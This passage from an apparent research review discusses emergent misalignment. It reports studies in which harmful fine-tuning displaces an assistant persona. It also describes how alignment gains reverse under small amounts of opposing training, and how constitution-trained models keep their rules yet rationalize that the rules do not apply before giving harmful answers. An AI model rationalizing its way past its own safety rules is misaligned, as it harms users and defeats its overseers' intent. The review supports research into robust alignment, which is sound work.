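Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar changes in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Harmful fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and suppressed features for the assistant's identity. They searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that controlled misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that fine-tuning brings out characters from pre-training and weakens the assistant persona, rather than just teaching bad habits.

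Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning can help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. The outcome of fine-tuning therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned.

Wang and colleagues also found that the change was easy to reverse. They took the version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice, using 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The assistant persona had evidently survived the harmful training well enough for a small amount of good data to restore it.

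The recovery was incomplete. In a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original rates after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so restoring the assistant's general character didn't fully remove the habit of writing insecure code that had displaced it.

Heavier safety training may make the persona harder to displace, but the evidence is mixed. After supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But when reinforcement learning rewarded bad answers, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. The results could differ because supervised fine-tuning supplies the bad answers directly, while reinforcement learning can reward only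 answers that the model produces, and a firmly trained assistant rarely produces bad ones.

### A return towards pre-training

Further training might also weaken the assistant by bringing the model closer to its pre-trained state. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, and predicts that further training will worsen its fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

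|D_pre| · Δ_pre ≈ |D_align| · Δ_align

|D| is the size of a dataset, and Δ is the increase in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should worsen about 1,000 times as much. But the theory assumes that the model has learned all the data together, whereas developers train in stages, so this is at best a rough guide.

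Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more of the first training started with higher scores, but a small amount of the second made their scores fall faster and end up lower than those of models given less. The fall then slowed.

This pattern was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones showed a faster decline at first and a slower one afterwards. TinyLlama showed the same trend as its pre-training increased from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

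These results show that recent training can be easy to reverse, but they don't show that the models were returning to their pre-trained distribution. Training on negative reviews would make any model more negative. If the models were simply returning to where they began, we'd expect those with more positive training to become as negative as the others, not more negative. Ji and colleagues also measured sentiment and safety, so we can't tell from their results which persona was writing.

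Schreiber and Goldstein tested much larger models and also found no sign that scale alone protects a persona from further training. Larger models were more likely to become misaligned, and models that started out better aligned generally lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). Part of that correlation may arise because a model with a higher starting score can lose more.

### When later rewards oppose the character

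Character training can slow the displacement of a persona without preventing it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the versions trained on a constitution. By step 120, the rates were about the same. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted the training about as well, so the delay didn't come specifically from that rule.

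The character-trained models retained their rules but stopped acting on them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers.

Khursheed and colleagues then tried to restore the refusals by putting the constitution in the context or by starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

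### Resisting context and resisting training

A persona's resistance to context is different from its resistance to further training. Suppose the man from the earlier example writes a message that is 100 times as likely in a conversation with Dana as in one with the assistant. As context, the message raises Dana's log-odds by log 100, or 4.6 nats, however small her prior is.

Fine-tuning on the same message has a different effect. In the simplest case, training can change only Dana's prior log-odds, ℓ, and the strength of its push on them is

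d log P(message) / dℓ = q′ − q

where q is Dana's prior probability and q′ is her probability after the message. If q is 0.001, then q′ is about 0.09, and so is the push. If q is one in a million, the push is about 0.0001, or roughly 900 times weaker. A sharper prior would therefore make the model resist this training much more strongly, even though the message would still add 4.6 nats as context.

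But real training can also change how the assistant itself writes without making Dana more likely, and a sharp prior doesn't prevent this. A model whose persona lasts through hundreds of turns of conversation could therefore still lose it after a few dozen training steps.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide some evidence that fine-tuning can make a model easier to influence through context before it changes the model's default behavior. When they stopped training Qwen3-235B on insecure code early enough, it showed no significant misalignment on ordinary prompts but behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't show this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study in which insecure code in the context caused no broad misalignment, although fine-tuning on such code can cause it.

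Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a model's resistance to harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning. The prompts assigned it a bad medical persona or asked for mental health answers that the rules forbid, and the fine-tuning taught it to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far alignment scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Comparison model | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
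| Harmful medical persona prompt | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Harmful mental health prompt | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, average of two health tests | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, average of three broader tests | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The model trained on beneficial traits held up better in every row. It responded to a helpful medical persona prompt about as much as the comparison model did, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore its context. A discount λ that weakened all evidence equally would also have reduced the effect of the helpful prompt.

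However, the better resistance to fine-tuning could come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model in those tests had not yet been through that stage. The prompt tests do not have this problem, since their comparison model had received the same amount of reinforcement learning without the beneficial traits. But they put a single persona instruction before each conversation, so they measure resistance to requested role-play. A model that passes them might still drift over a long conversation.
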